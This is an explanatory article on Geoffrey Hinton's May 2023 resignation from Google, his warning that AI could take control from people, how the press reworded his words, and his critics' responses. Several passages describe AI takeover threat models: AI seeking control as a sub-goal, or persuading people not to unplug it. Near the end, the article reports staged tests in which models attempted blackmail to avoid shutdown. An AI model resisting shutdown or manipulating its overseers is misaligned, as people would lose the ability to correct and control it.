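# Geoffrey Hinton's "blow the whistle" statement of May 2023

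## Why did Hinton leave Google, and what had he changed his mind about?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he was leaving Google. The next day he told CNN that he was "just a scientist" who wanted "to sort of blow the whistle" on AI that could take control from people. Hinton, then 75, had thought for most of his career that this prospect was too remote to worry about.

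A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The Times reporter Cade Metz (2023) recounted in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton took up the idea in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in it. In the 1980s he helped develop back-propagation, the method nearly all such networks now use to learn, and left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to identify common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024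 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### The resignation

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023. On Thursday 27 April he spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but he would not tell Metz what they discussed. Metz had interviewed him that week at his house in Toronto, and the story ran on Monday 1 May. By then more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of new AI systems, and 19 current and former leaders of an academic society for AI had issued a separate warning. Hinton signed neither. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or any other company in public until he had quit.

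Hinton gave the fullest list of his reasons on the day of the announcement, to a journalist from the Spectator, a British magazine, who met him at his home in north London ten minutes after the Times broke the news. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports that he called his reasons "complicated" and gave three. He found it harder and harder to hold on to the fine details that technical work demands. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought this would be "much more credible" coming from someone who had left. He had also noticed himself holding back. Even if Google did not tell him what to say, he thought anyone who works for an organisation inevitably censors themselves to some extent.

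On 3 May Hinton spoke by video link at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. According to Coconote's automatic transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he again gave his age as the first reason for leaving. He said that his memory was worse, that he forgot things when he programmed, and that "it was time to retire". His second reason was that he had changed his mind about how computer models compare with the brain. Near the end he mentioned a professor, once junior and now "middle ranked", who had told him to speak out because people were blind to the danger and would listen to him. Hinton did not name the professor, but it was probably Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, since Toronto Life's profile of Hinton, *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), reports that Grosse urged him to speak up.

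Hinton gave a different emphasis in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He said he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). His wish to talk freely about AI safety at the MIT Technology Review conference determined only "the precise timing". He said he could have talked about it as an employee, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but it felt wrong to him to say things that would damage a company while he worked for it.

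These accounts match each other more closely than they match the version most readers saw. Fortune (2023) reported on 4 May that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". Whenever Hinton listed his reasons, he put age first, and his wish to speak explains the timing of his departure better than the decision to leave. The dates support his account, since he gave notice in April and the conference was on 3 May. He is partly to blame for the simpler version, though, because he left age out of the one-sentence explanation he posted on Twitter on 1 May.

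### What he disputed in the Times story

Hinton wrote that tweet as a correction, complaining that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which "has acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* reproduced the tweet in full.

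Metz wrote that Hinton had quit to speak freely about the risks of AI, which is Hinton's own account. But he also wrote that Hinton had joined critics who say the companies are "racing toward danger", and that he had refrained from criticizing Google publicly until he quit. A reader who puts those two sentences together will expect Hinton to attack Google, but he did not. He told Lazarus that Google had behaved well by keeping its chatbots back while it led the field, and that it had "no choice" but to release them once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft. At EmTech he said he did not think Google had done anything wrong. However, by Hypebeast's account, he had told the Times that Google was a "proper steward" of AI until 2022, and a journalist could fairly take that "until" as mild criticism.

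Hinton also complained about how his regrets were reported. Metz wrote that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work, and quoted what Hinton called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he had not. On the same day Fortune (2023) reported without the qualifier that he "regrets the work he has devoted his life to", and the education company DeepLearning.AI titled its item *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. When the moderator at EmTech asked about regrets, Hinton said that Metz had "tried very hard" to get him to say he had some, and that he had eventually said "maybe slight regrets", which "got reported as has regrets". He did not believe he had made any bad decisions, because it was perfectly reasonable in the 1970s and 1980s to study how to make neural networks, and the present stage was not foreseeable. He had said much the same to Lazarus on 1 May, telling him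 that the decision might have turned out to be unfortunate but was wise at the time.

Metz's phrase "a part of him" is close to Hinton's "slight regrets", so Hinton's complaint fits the retellings better than it fits what Metz wrote. TIME later repeated the unqualified version, writing of "his regrets over helping bring that technology into existence".

### The argument that changed his mind

Hinton's worry starts from a comparison between two ways of learning. Understanding it requires a rough idea of how a neural network learns, which he explained at EmTech using the example of a program that detects birds. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through layers of simple detectors. The lowest layer responds to edges, the next to combinations of edges that might be a beak or an eye, and a higher one to a beak and an eye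 in the right positions. A detector's response depends on its weights, the numbers that store the strengths of its connections.

Setting all those weights by hand would be more or less impossible, so they start out random. The network's first answer to a picture of a bird is therefore useless, such as a probability of 0.5 that it is a bird. Back-propagation sends the error backwards through the network and works out, for every weight, how to change it slightly to improve the answer, perhaps to 0.501. After a great many of these changes, the network can recognise birds. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learns by the same method to predict the next word, using large amounts of text.

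Everything the network has learned is in its weights, and on a digital computer those are numbers that anyone can copy exactly. Suppose, Hinton said, that 10,000 copies of one model run on different machines and each looks at different data. Each copy works out how it would change the weights to deal with what it has seen. The copies then share these proposals and all of them adopt the average. If copy number *i* proposes the change Δᵢ, every copy makes the change

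(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀₀) / 10,000

and the 10,000 copies stay identical, each now holding something learned from data that it never saw.

Brains cannot do this because no two have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one would be useless in another. A person who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it in sentences, which Hinton called "a long, painful process", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He asked the audience to imagine one doctor who has seen a thousand patients and another who has seen 100 million. The second will have noticed trends that do not show up in a thousand cases, and will know rare diseases that the first has seen once or never.

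He came to this view through a project that went wrong. Towards the end of his time at Google, he was looking for ways to run language models on much less energy, using analog hardware that works more like the brain. The brain runs on about 12 watts, according to Toronto Life, while ChatGPT's computers use a gigawatt-hour a day by one estimate. His more brain-like AI used less power, but it performed worse and could pass on what it knew only slowly, as a teacher does to a student. Hinton found that digital models were better than brains because they could copy what they knew exactly, and that this copying depended on the precisely made, power-hungry machines he had been trying to replace.

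His second argument was about capacity. He estimated that the large language models of 2023 had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 probably knew a thousand times as much as a person. By those figures, it held 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Hinton concluded that back-propagation might be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

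This is the weaker of his two arguments. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, and nobody knows how to count what a person knows. A brain also uses its connections for seeing, moving and remembering personal experiences, which a test of general knowledge would not measure. GPT-4 had learned from far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. At least part of its lead therefore came from more training text and not from a better algorithm. The argument from copying does not depend on these estimates. Developers already train large models in roughly the way Hinton described, by dividing the data among many chips and combining the resulting changes.

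The models' abilities also impressed him. He had long regarded explaining a joke as a landmark that would show a machine really understood, and a Google language model called PaLM could do it. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus. In 2025 he called it the closest he had come to a eureka moment.

GPT-4 gave him another example, which he described at EmTech. He told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. Hinton granted that this is not the natural solution, but it works, and finding it required taking account of what fading is and how long it takes. He put this kind of reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90. One puzzle is only anecdotal evidence, but it showed a network trained to predict words doing common-sense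 reasoning about time and change, which had been very hard to achieve with symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules.

Hinton thought a better learner would become a threat if it could set its own sub-goals, because gaining more control is a useful step towards almost any goal. He expected people to let such systems do this sooner or later.

### How sudden was the change?

"I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Fortune quoted. He said at EmTech that he had changed his mind completely "over the last few months". He told the Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but that he "obviously" no longer thought so. Toronto Life gave his new estimate as five to 20 years. He mentioned the same two figures to Lazarus, but as what "many people think".

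Hinton had said some of this publicly while he still worked for Google. In CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In* (2023), published on 25 March, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. He would say only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, has a longer transcript, in which he declines to rule out five years and jokes that the probability of extinction is somewhere between naught and 100 per cent. In that exchange he focused mostly on people, above all on what Vladimir Putin might do with autonomous weapons.

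Five weeks later he told Lazarus there was "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he said anyone with so little understanding of what is going on should say 50 per cent. Either he had grown more worried in those weeks, or he was speaking more freely because he had given notice. His remarks about self-censorship make the second explanation plausible, but the interviews alone cannot establish which is right.

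Metz put the change earlier, in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems that used much larger amounts of data. That agrees with the story about PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, and roughly with Hinton's recollection in 2025 of "a eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On this evidence, the change took some months, perhaps most of a year, and was well under way before he gave notice.

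Hinton had already expressed concerns about AI in 2015. After giving the keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting in London that year, he talked with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book had made the dangers of superintelligent machines a public topic. According to the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Metz wrote in 2023 that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer whenever people asked him that question, but had stopped. The magazine's reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton answered that less intelligent things had "not a good track record" of controlling more intelligent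 ones, though a baby controlling its mother might be an exception. He used the same exception with Lazarus in 2023.

Hinton had doubted that people could control a cleverer machine, the central premise of his warning, for more than seven years before he gave it. He had been able to set that doubt aside as a matter for the 2070s, and he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from people. He changed his mind about the timetable and about whether the brain was the better learner, which by his own count he had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field. "Suddenly" is a fair word for those two changes, but not for his doubt about control. In 2025 he conceded that others had recognised the existential threat 20 years earlier, and some of his critics have complained that he spoke up too late.

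Five to 20 years from 2023 is 2028 to 2043. By late 2026, AI models matched or beat skilled people on many tasks with checkable answers but still trailed them on work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 it reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to audio production, and human reviewers decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according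 to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on the work of his research group, Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

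## What did Hinton say on CNN, at EmTech Digital and to the Guardian?

Hinton gave several interviews in the week he left Google, and the whistle phrase comes from one that CNN broadcast on the afternoon of Tuesday 2 May. The fullest record is the rush transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023). Rush transcripts are made quickly and not corrected, and this one has obvious mistakes. In it, Hinton worries about AI "manipulating electrics", where he must have said "elections". He also cites "a few examples" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. CNN's written story about the interview, Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, has "very few examples", which is what Hinton's argument needs. The whistle sentence is identical in both.

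### The CNN interview

The presenter, Jake Tapper, began by asking how AI could kill people. Hinton said that a system much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation, because it would have learned that from them, and that it could program its way around any restrictions. Tapper asked whether the answer was to pull the plug or to add more safeguards. Hinton said it was not clear to him that anyone could solve the problem, and that he had no solution and just wanted people to be aware that it was serious. He said he had not signed the open letter asking for a pause because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped, and a pause would be very hard to verify.

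Tapper then brought up "some whistleblowers" who had been warning about AI for several years, and named Timnit Gebru. Fortune (2023) described her the next day as a scientist who had studied the harms of large language models before companies put them into wide commercial use. Tapper said Google had forced Gebru out for voicing "his" concerns, and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton pointed out that Gebru is a woman, and Tapper apologised. Hinton then said the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his own. He thought speaking up was easier "if you leave the company first", and he did not consider their worries "as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

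He never said whether he wished he had supported them. The second sentence is an odd comment on Gebru, who by Tapper's account lost her job for speaking up. It makes more sense as an explanation of his own silence. The third is almost true by definition, since a program that discriminates or spreads false information does not threaten to end humanity. But Tapper had asked about support, and Hinton replied by ranking Gebru's concerns below his own. An interviewer for Fast Company later said he had "downplayed" them.

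On Friday 5 May he made the same distinction more carefully on PBS NewsHour. According to the transcript from Bennett and Cuevas, he listed fake news, polarisation, unemployment, bias and discrimination as risks that many other people talk about, and said he wanted to talk about a different one. When Geoff Bennett, the presenter, told him some experts thought this was a distraction from immediate harms, Hinton said he did not want to distract from those. He called them "very important concerns" and said people should be working on them too.

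On CNN, Tapper moved on from Gebru to a clip of Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who thought AI probably needed some types of regulation. Hinton agreed, and Tapper asked what that regulation should look like. Hinton said he was "not an expert on how to do regulation". He was "just a scientist" who had "suddenly realized" that AI systems were getting smarter than people. He said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and tell people that they ought to be seriously worried about "how we stop these things getting control". He added that it was going to be very hard and that he wished he had the solutions but did not.

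With that line, Hinton was partly declining to answer the question. In calling himself "just a scientist", he was contrasting himself with somebody who knows how to write rules, though the phrase sounds like general modesty on its own. He first said he was no expert on regulation, then gave his warning, then said he had no solutions.

He may also have picked up the phrase from Tapper's earlier question. By the transcript's time stamps, Hinton used it about three minutes into the interview, after Tapper had said "whistleblowers" twice. He did not use it at EmTech the next day or on PBS that Friday, where nobody had used the word to him. But it is a common idiom, and he could easily have had it in mind before the interview.

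Tapper asked Hinton whether technology companies and governments, including China's, should meet to agree on rules. Hinton thought it would be very hard to stop people using AI to manipulate elections or fight wars with robots, because countries' interests conflict on those issues. He thought the United States and China might be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover, because everyone would lose, as in a nuclear war. Finally, Tapper asked whether the companies had too much money and power at stake to be part of the solution. Hinton said they were "the people most likely to be able to see" how to keep AI under control.

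### EmTech Digital and the Guardian

Hinton repeated his warning the next day at EmTech Digital. The moderator, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, said that talk meant little without action and asked what the people listening to Hinton that week should do. Hinton wished the threat from AI were like climate change, where the remedy is painful but obvious: stop burning carbon. He knew of no similar remedy that would stop AI from taking over. He did not think people would stop developing it, because it would be so useful in medicine and everywhere else. He said they needed to solve what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that systems smarter than people still do things that benefit people, and to do so in a world where some people want to build robot soldiers.

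"So I'm sorry," Hinton said, according to Coconote's automatic transcript, "I'm sounding the alarm". He wished he had "a nice simple solution I could push", but he did not. This closely matches his CNN answer. Brown quoted the alarm near the top of her report of the talk and the lack of a solution towards the end, but left out the "sorry".

Later an audience member asked about jobs and other social effects over the next one to five years. The transcript garbles the start of Hinton's reply, but he seems to have said that his warning was about AI taking control, that lots of other people had talked about the economic effects, and that he did not consider himself an expert on those. But he gave the example of someone he knew who answered letters of complaint for a health service, and who now spent five minutes on each letter instead of 25 because ChatGPT wrote the reply, which only needed checking.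 Hinton expected huge gains in productivity from similar uses. He feared that these gains would put people out of work and make the rich richer and the poor poorer, and thought that a basic income might help.

The Guardian had published its interview by the morning of 4 May. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, quoted it in Fortune at 7:09 a.m. New York time, and The Decoder (2023) summarised it the same day. Hinton may have spoken to the paper before or after his EmTech talk. In the interview, he said requests to talk had arrived every two minutes since his resignation, including from the White House, Elon Musk and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

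Hinton told the Guardian he was "not a policy guy" but "just someone who's suddenly become aware" of a danger that something really bad could happen. He again brought up carbon, and again could not see as simple a solution for AI. He used "just" and "suddenly" in the CNN line too, and in both places he was explaining what he could not offer. Royle does not give the question he was answering, though she put his words under a heading about advice for policymakers.

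Hinton was not a policy specialist, but he gave several opinions on policy. In the same interview he called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of the media and of "the means of computation". He said he tended to disagree with the US government about national security. For example, he was sure the defence department considered itself the only safe hands for AI, though it was the only group that had ever used nuclear weapons. He said Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect in a capitalist system, but the law required it to serve its shareholders, which is "a very different thing" from serving everybody. On PBS he said developers should put roughly equal resources into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control. Fox Business, in *'Godfather of artificial intelligence' says AI is close to being smarter than us*, reported that he wanted a global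 agreement on AI weapons similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997.

So his disclaimers are accurate if they mean that he did not know how to keep control of a machine smarter than people, or what a regulator should require in the meantime. But he did have something to say about politics.

Hinton stated his purpose most plainly on PBS. When Bennett remarked that technology was moving much faster than laws and treaties, Hinton replied that he had "gone public" to attract more resources and "many more creative scientists" to the problem.

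| Date | Occasion | Question | Hinton's words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | CNN interview | What should regulation look like? | "just a scientist"; "I want to sort of blow the whistle" | CNN |
| 3 May | EmTech Digital | What should we do about it? | "I'm sounding the alarm" | Coconote |
| In print by 4 May | Guardian interview | Not reported | "I'm not a policy guy"; "just someone who's suddenly become aware" | Royle |
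| 5 May | PBS NewsHour | What would it take to pass laws and agree treaties in time? | "I have gone public" | Bennett and Cuevas |

Hinton seems to have spoken more often of sounding the alarm. He did so again in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, an interview at his home in London, where he said that nobody really knew what was going to happen and that he was "just sounding the alarm". He used the whistle phrase only on CNN, though his remarks in the other interviews were similar enough that it is easy to attribute the phrase to them too. He did not use it at EmTech, and neither Royle nor The Decoder reports him using it to the Guardian.

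### How reporters changed the line

CNN made the first and most influential change to Hinton's wording. He had said "I want to sort of" blow the whistle, but Korn's headline and opening sentence said he "decided he had to", which turns a loosely expressed wish into a duty. She also added a target, "the technology he helped develop". People usually blow the whistle on someone or something, but Hinton hadn't named a target and had gone straight on to what he wanted to say.

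Korn did quote the original sentence in full directly below, so an attentive reader could see the difference. But she left out the question about regulation that Hinton was answering and his remark that he was no expert. She also left out the exchange about Gebru, in which Tapper had used the word "whistleblowers". She did report, at the end, that Hinton had no solution.

The loss of "sort of" in later versions is easier to excuse than the change from "want" to "had to", because Hinton says "sort of" often. At EmTech he said that GPT-4 had "sort of" common-sense knowledge and was doing "sort of sensible reasoning", and that he "sort of" believed large language models would be very helpful. He may have used it deliberately to show that he meant "blow the whistle" loosely, but it could just as well be a habit of speech.

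Fox Business made a similar change, reporting that Hinton "felt compelled" to blow the whistle. It also attributed the statement to "media interviews", in the plural, although it quotes only CNN for the phrase. The article draws on Hinton's conversations with the New York Times and MIT Technology Review too, so the plural probably came from merging several interviews into one summary. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives the sentence accurately, including "sort of", but it too omits the question and the disclaimer about regulation.

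The heaviest edit of Hinton's words was on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an item from the programme On the Media. The host, Brooke Gladstone, says that Hinton left Google "specifically so that he could", and a recording of Hinton completes her sentence with "Blow the whistle". The producers had cut his opening words, "I want to sort of". The edit presented his description of his warning as his reason for resigning, although he put his age first whenever he listed his reasons.

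The producers also joined two separate answers. Hinton had told Tapper that it was going to be very hard to stop AI from getting control, and then that he did not have the solutions. The recording leaves out the second statement and jumps to the middle of his next answer, where he says "but for the existential threat of AI taking over" everyone is in the same boat. On CNN, that "but" had contrasted a takeover with election manipulation and robot wars, where he thought agreement between countries would be very hard to get. The recording omits those examples too, so the contrast no longer makes sense.

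Gladstone had a practical reason to want CNN's clip, because without it the item would have had nothing from Hinton about AI taking control. She had recorded the rest of the interview in January, when he still worked at Google. He told her then that he was hesitant to predict more than about five years ahead, and he named autonomous weapons as the use of AI that concerned him.

Some changes to Hinton's words were plain mistakes. An opinion piece of 25 May in West Hawaii Today (2023) quotes him as saying that people should worry "about trying to stop these things", where he had said "about how we stop". The slip is small, but it drops the important word, "how", because Hinton's difficulty was that he did not know how to stop them.

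GZERO Media (2025) introduced a December television interview with Hinton by telling viewers that "the godfather has become a whistleblower". Hinton had not called himself a whistleblower on CNN, at EmTech or on PBS. Tapper had used the word, but for Gebru and others like her.

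## How did colleagues and critics respond?

Several of Hinton's harshest critics had left Google before him, on much worse terms. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Gebru left in a dispute over a research paper. Google fired Mitchell eleven weeks later. Hinton worked for Google throughout, and his critics wanted to know why he had not stood up for them.

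### What happened to Gebru and Mitchell

Gebru had written the paper with six other people, four of them from Google. It dealt with the risks of large language models, including, according to Startup Daily, their environmental impact, built-in biases, systems that serve only business needs, and large-scale misinformation. Google was already using such a model in its search engine. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the paper had passed internal review and been submitted to a conference when Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw it or take the Google names off. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed flaws, which he could read to Gebru but not send her. As Gebru remembers it, the unnamed reviewers found the paper too bleak and said Google had engineered its own uses of the models to avoid the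 problems.

On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process. If Google refused, she would leave once she had settled her team. The same day she wrote to an email list for women in Google's main AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. She added that parts of the second email were not how Google expected a manager to behave.

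Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said she was fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that it ignored research on reducing the problems it described, according to Kahn (2020) in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sent drafts to people who build language models and others likely to disagree with her. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition supporting her.

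The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events. Gebru set conditions and said she would leave, but at a later date, after a handover. Google chose to end her employment immediately, so "fired" seems more accurate than "resigned".

Mitchell's case is harder to judge. She publicly criticised Google over Gebru's firing, then used a script to search her company email for evidence of discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, it accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Sources inside Google told Simonite that she was retrieving her own notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Both accounts could be true, since such notes might well contain private details about colleagues. Mitchell tweeted that she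 and her team were being "increasingly punished" for the trauma of Gebru's firing, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021).

Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it fired Mitchell but did not release the findings. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that an email to staff that day included the head of research's admission that the matter "should have been handled with more sensitivity".

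### Objections to Hinton himself

Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal (O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She left Google in 2019. She says the company forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. She was blunter than Mitchell, calling Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said she had not seen him at the rallies, or heard any support from him when Google hired what she called a union-busting firm.

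She said that raising concerns only works if the people who raise them are safe, so a colleague who does nothing when the company punishes them is "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". Hinton had said on CNN that speaking up is easier after leaving. She agreed but did not think it was more effective, because employees who act together can refuse to do the work.

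Olson (2023) made a related complaint in her Bloomberg column, *AI's 'Godfather' Should Have Spoken Up Sooner*. She wrote that Hinton's warning would have done more good several years earlier, when researchers without "retirement to fall back on" were raising the alarm. She thought his fame might have protected him. Whittaker told Olson that going up against Google was "really, really scary" and had cost her thousands of dollars in lawyers' fees.

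Hinton declined to answer Olson's questions and did not respond to Fast Company. His account of his change of mind partly answers Olson's criticism, because in 2020 he did not yet believe that AI would soon outsmart people and so could hardly have warned of it. It does not answer Whittaker's criticism, which has the best evidence of any. Gebru's dispute was about whether anonymous managers could suppress a paper, and a senior researcher could have objected to that whatever he thought about superintelligence. Whittaker admitted that she did not know Hinton well, and he may have helped in private, but he mentioned no such help when Tapper asked him directly about supporting the whistleblowers.

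Whittaker was annoyed by a pattern in which women had given warnings years earlier and lost their jobs for it. Her complaint does not bear on whether the danger is real. "I'm not arguing w the fact that AI poses risks," she tweeted, according to Thalen in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*.

At EmTech, Joe Castaldo of the Globe and Mail asked Hinton whether he would keep his investment in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models, and similar investments, and why. Hinton said he would keep his stake in Cohere, partly because the people there were his friends. He also expected language models to be very helpful. According to Coconote's transcript, he thought the technology "should be good" and that "it's the politics we need to fix", at least for problems such as employment. He treated the existential threat as a separate problem, for which people had to work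 out how to keep control.

That position is consistent, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. An investor in AI has a reason to prefer research on control to a halt in development, and Hinton did reject calls for a halt. He told the same audience that stopping "might be a rational thing to do" but would never happen. The investment does not explain the warning itself well. Cohere's chief executive was complaining about talk of superhuman machines that same day, although such talk may make AI companies look more valuable.

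### Objections to the warning

Some critics said Hinton was repeating what Gebru had said years before, and others said he was ignoring it. People of Color in Tech's *AI 'Godfather' Warns Of Better Form Of Intelligence As He Quits Google* (2023) included "Black Women Said It First" in its headline. That claim is fair if "it" means that large language models are dangerous. But Gebru's paper was about damage that such models already do or soon would, while Hinton mainly feared that AI would take control from people. Gebru had written, as Simonite quotes her, that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers.

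Mitchell thought Hinton had the wrong priorities. She listed discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography of women as harms already happening, and said he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". She called being able to do so a privilege. Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms were not existential when Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs felt them most, and she took Hinton to mean that the harms were not existential to him.

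Part of the disagreement is over the word "existential", which Hinton used for threats to humanity as a whole and Whittaker for threats to the lives of particular people. The rest depends on how likely a takeover is. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will reasonably agree with Mitchell, because the harms she describes are certain. If the chance is even a few per cent, the number of lives at stake makes Hinton's priority much easier to defend. Neither of them could establish the probability in May 2023, as Hinton had admitted to Lazarus.

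Whittaker also thought that Hinton's warning drew attention away from "what's real on the ground", including the power of the few companies that control AI. Hinton told PBS that he did not want this. The same day, he said that he "wouldn't like to devalue" climate change, though AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). At EmTech he said that a wider gap between rich and poor would make society more violent, and that society was "not designed" to use AI for everybody's good. He therefore addressed some nearer-term harms, but on PBS he only acknowledged discrimination. He and his critics had fairly similar views on corporate power. Gebru was asking that month for regulation and "something better than just a profit motive" (TechSpot, 2023), and Hinton, a self-described socialist, would probably have agreed.

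Nobody in this exchange offered evidence that worrying about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. O'Brien reported that the White House had called in the heads of several AI companies that week to discuss both near-term and long-term risks. This is a small sign that governments could consider the two together.

Whittaker also doubted the danger. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument about sub-goals does not depend on consciousness, and he expected a smarter system to talk people out of unplugging it. He compared those people to a two-year-old whose parent asks "do you want the peas or the cauliflower", and who does not realise that he could refuse both. The analogy shows how a machine might get round an off switch, but Hinton had no example of a machine that had done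 so.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, while he was an intern at Google. He told the Associated Press that the fearmongering about AI was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do and relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". He gave the example of models getting hold of nuclear weapons and causing an extinction, and said such talk harmed practical work on policy.

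Gomez was right that the models of 2023 could not do this, but Hinton was warning about their successors, and his case did not depend on nuclear weapons. Gomez's objection has also become weaker as models have learned to complete longer tasks. Their progress does not prove that AI will take over, but it is now easy to imagine AI soon rivaling skilled people. Hinton and Cohere's founders continued their argument on friendly terms. In 2025 he debated AI's promise and risks on stage with Nick Frosst, his former student and another of the founders, as the University of Toronto reported in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

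*A warning from the godfathers of AI* (Lambert, 2023) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and worked at Meta, expected AI to bring positive change. They still disagreed in July 2025. *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that by then Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%. He argued, against LeCun, that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. These attempts took place in staged tests, which are evidence that a model can devise such a plan but not that the plan would work.

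### Support

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the Associated Press on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with him. But he added that just saying "We're doomed" would not help. He attributed the difference to temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist.

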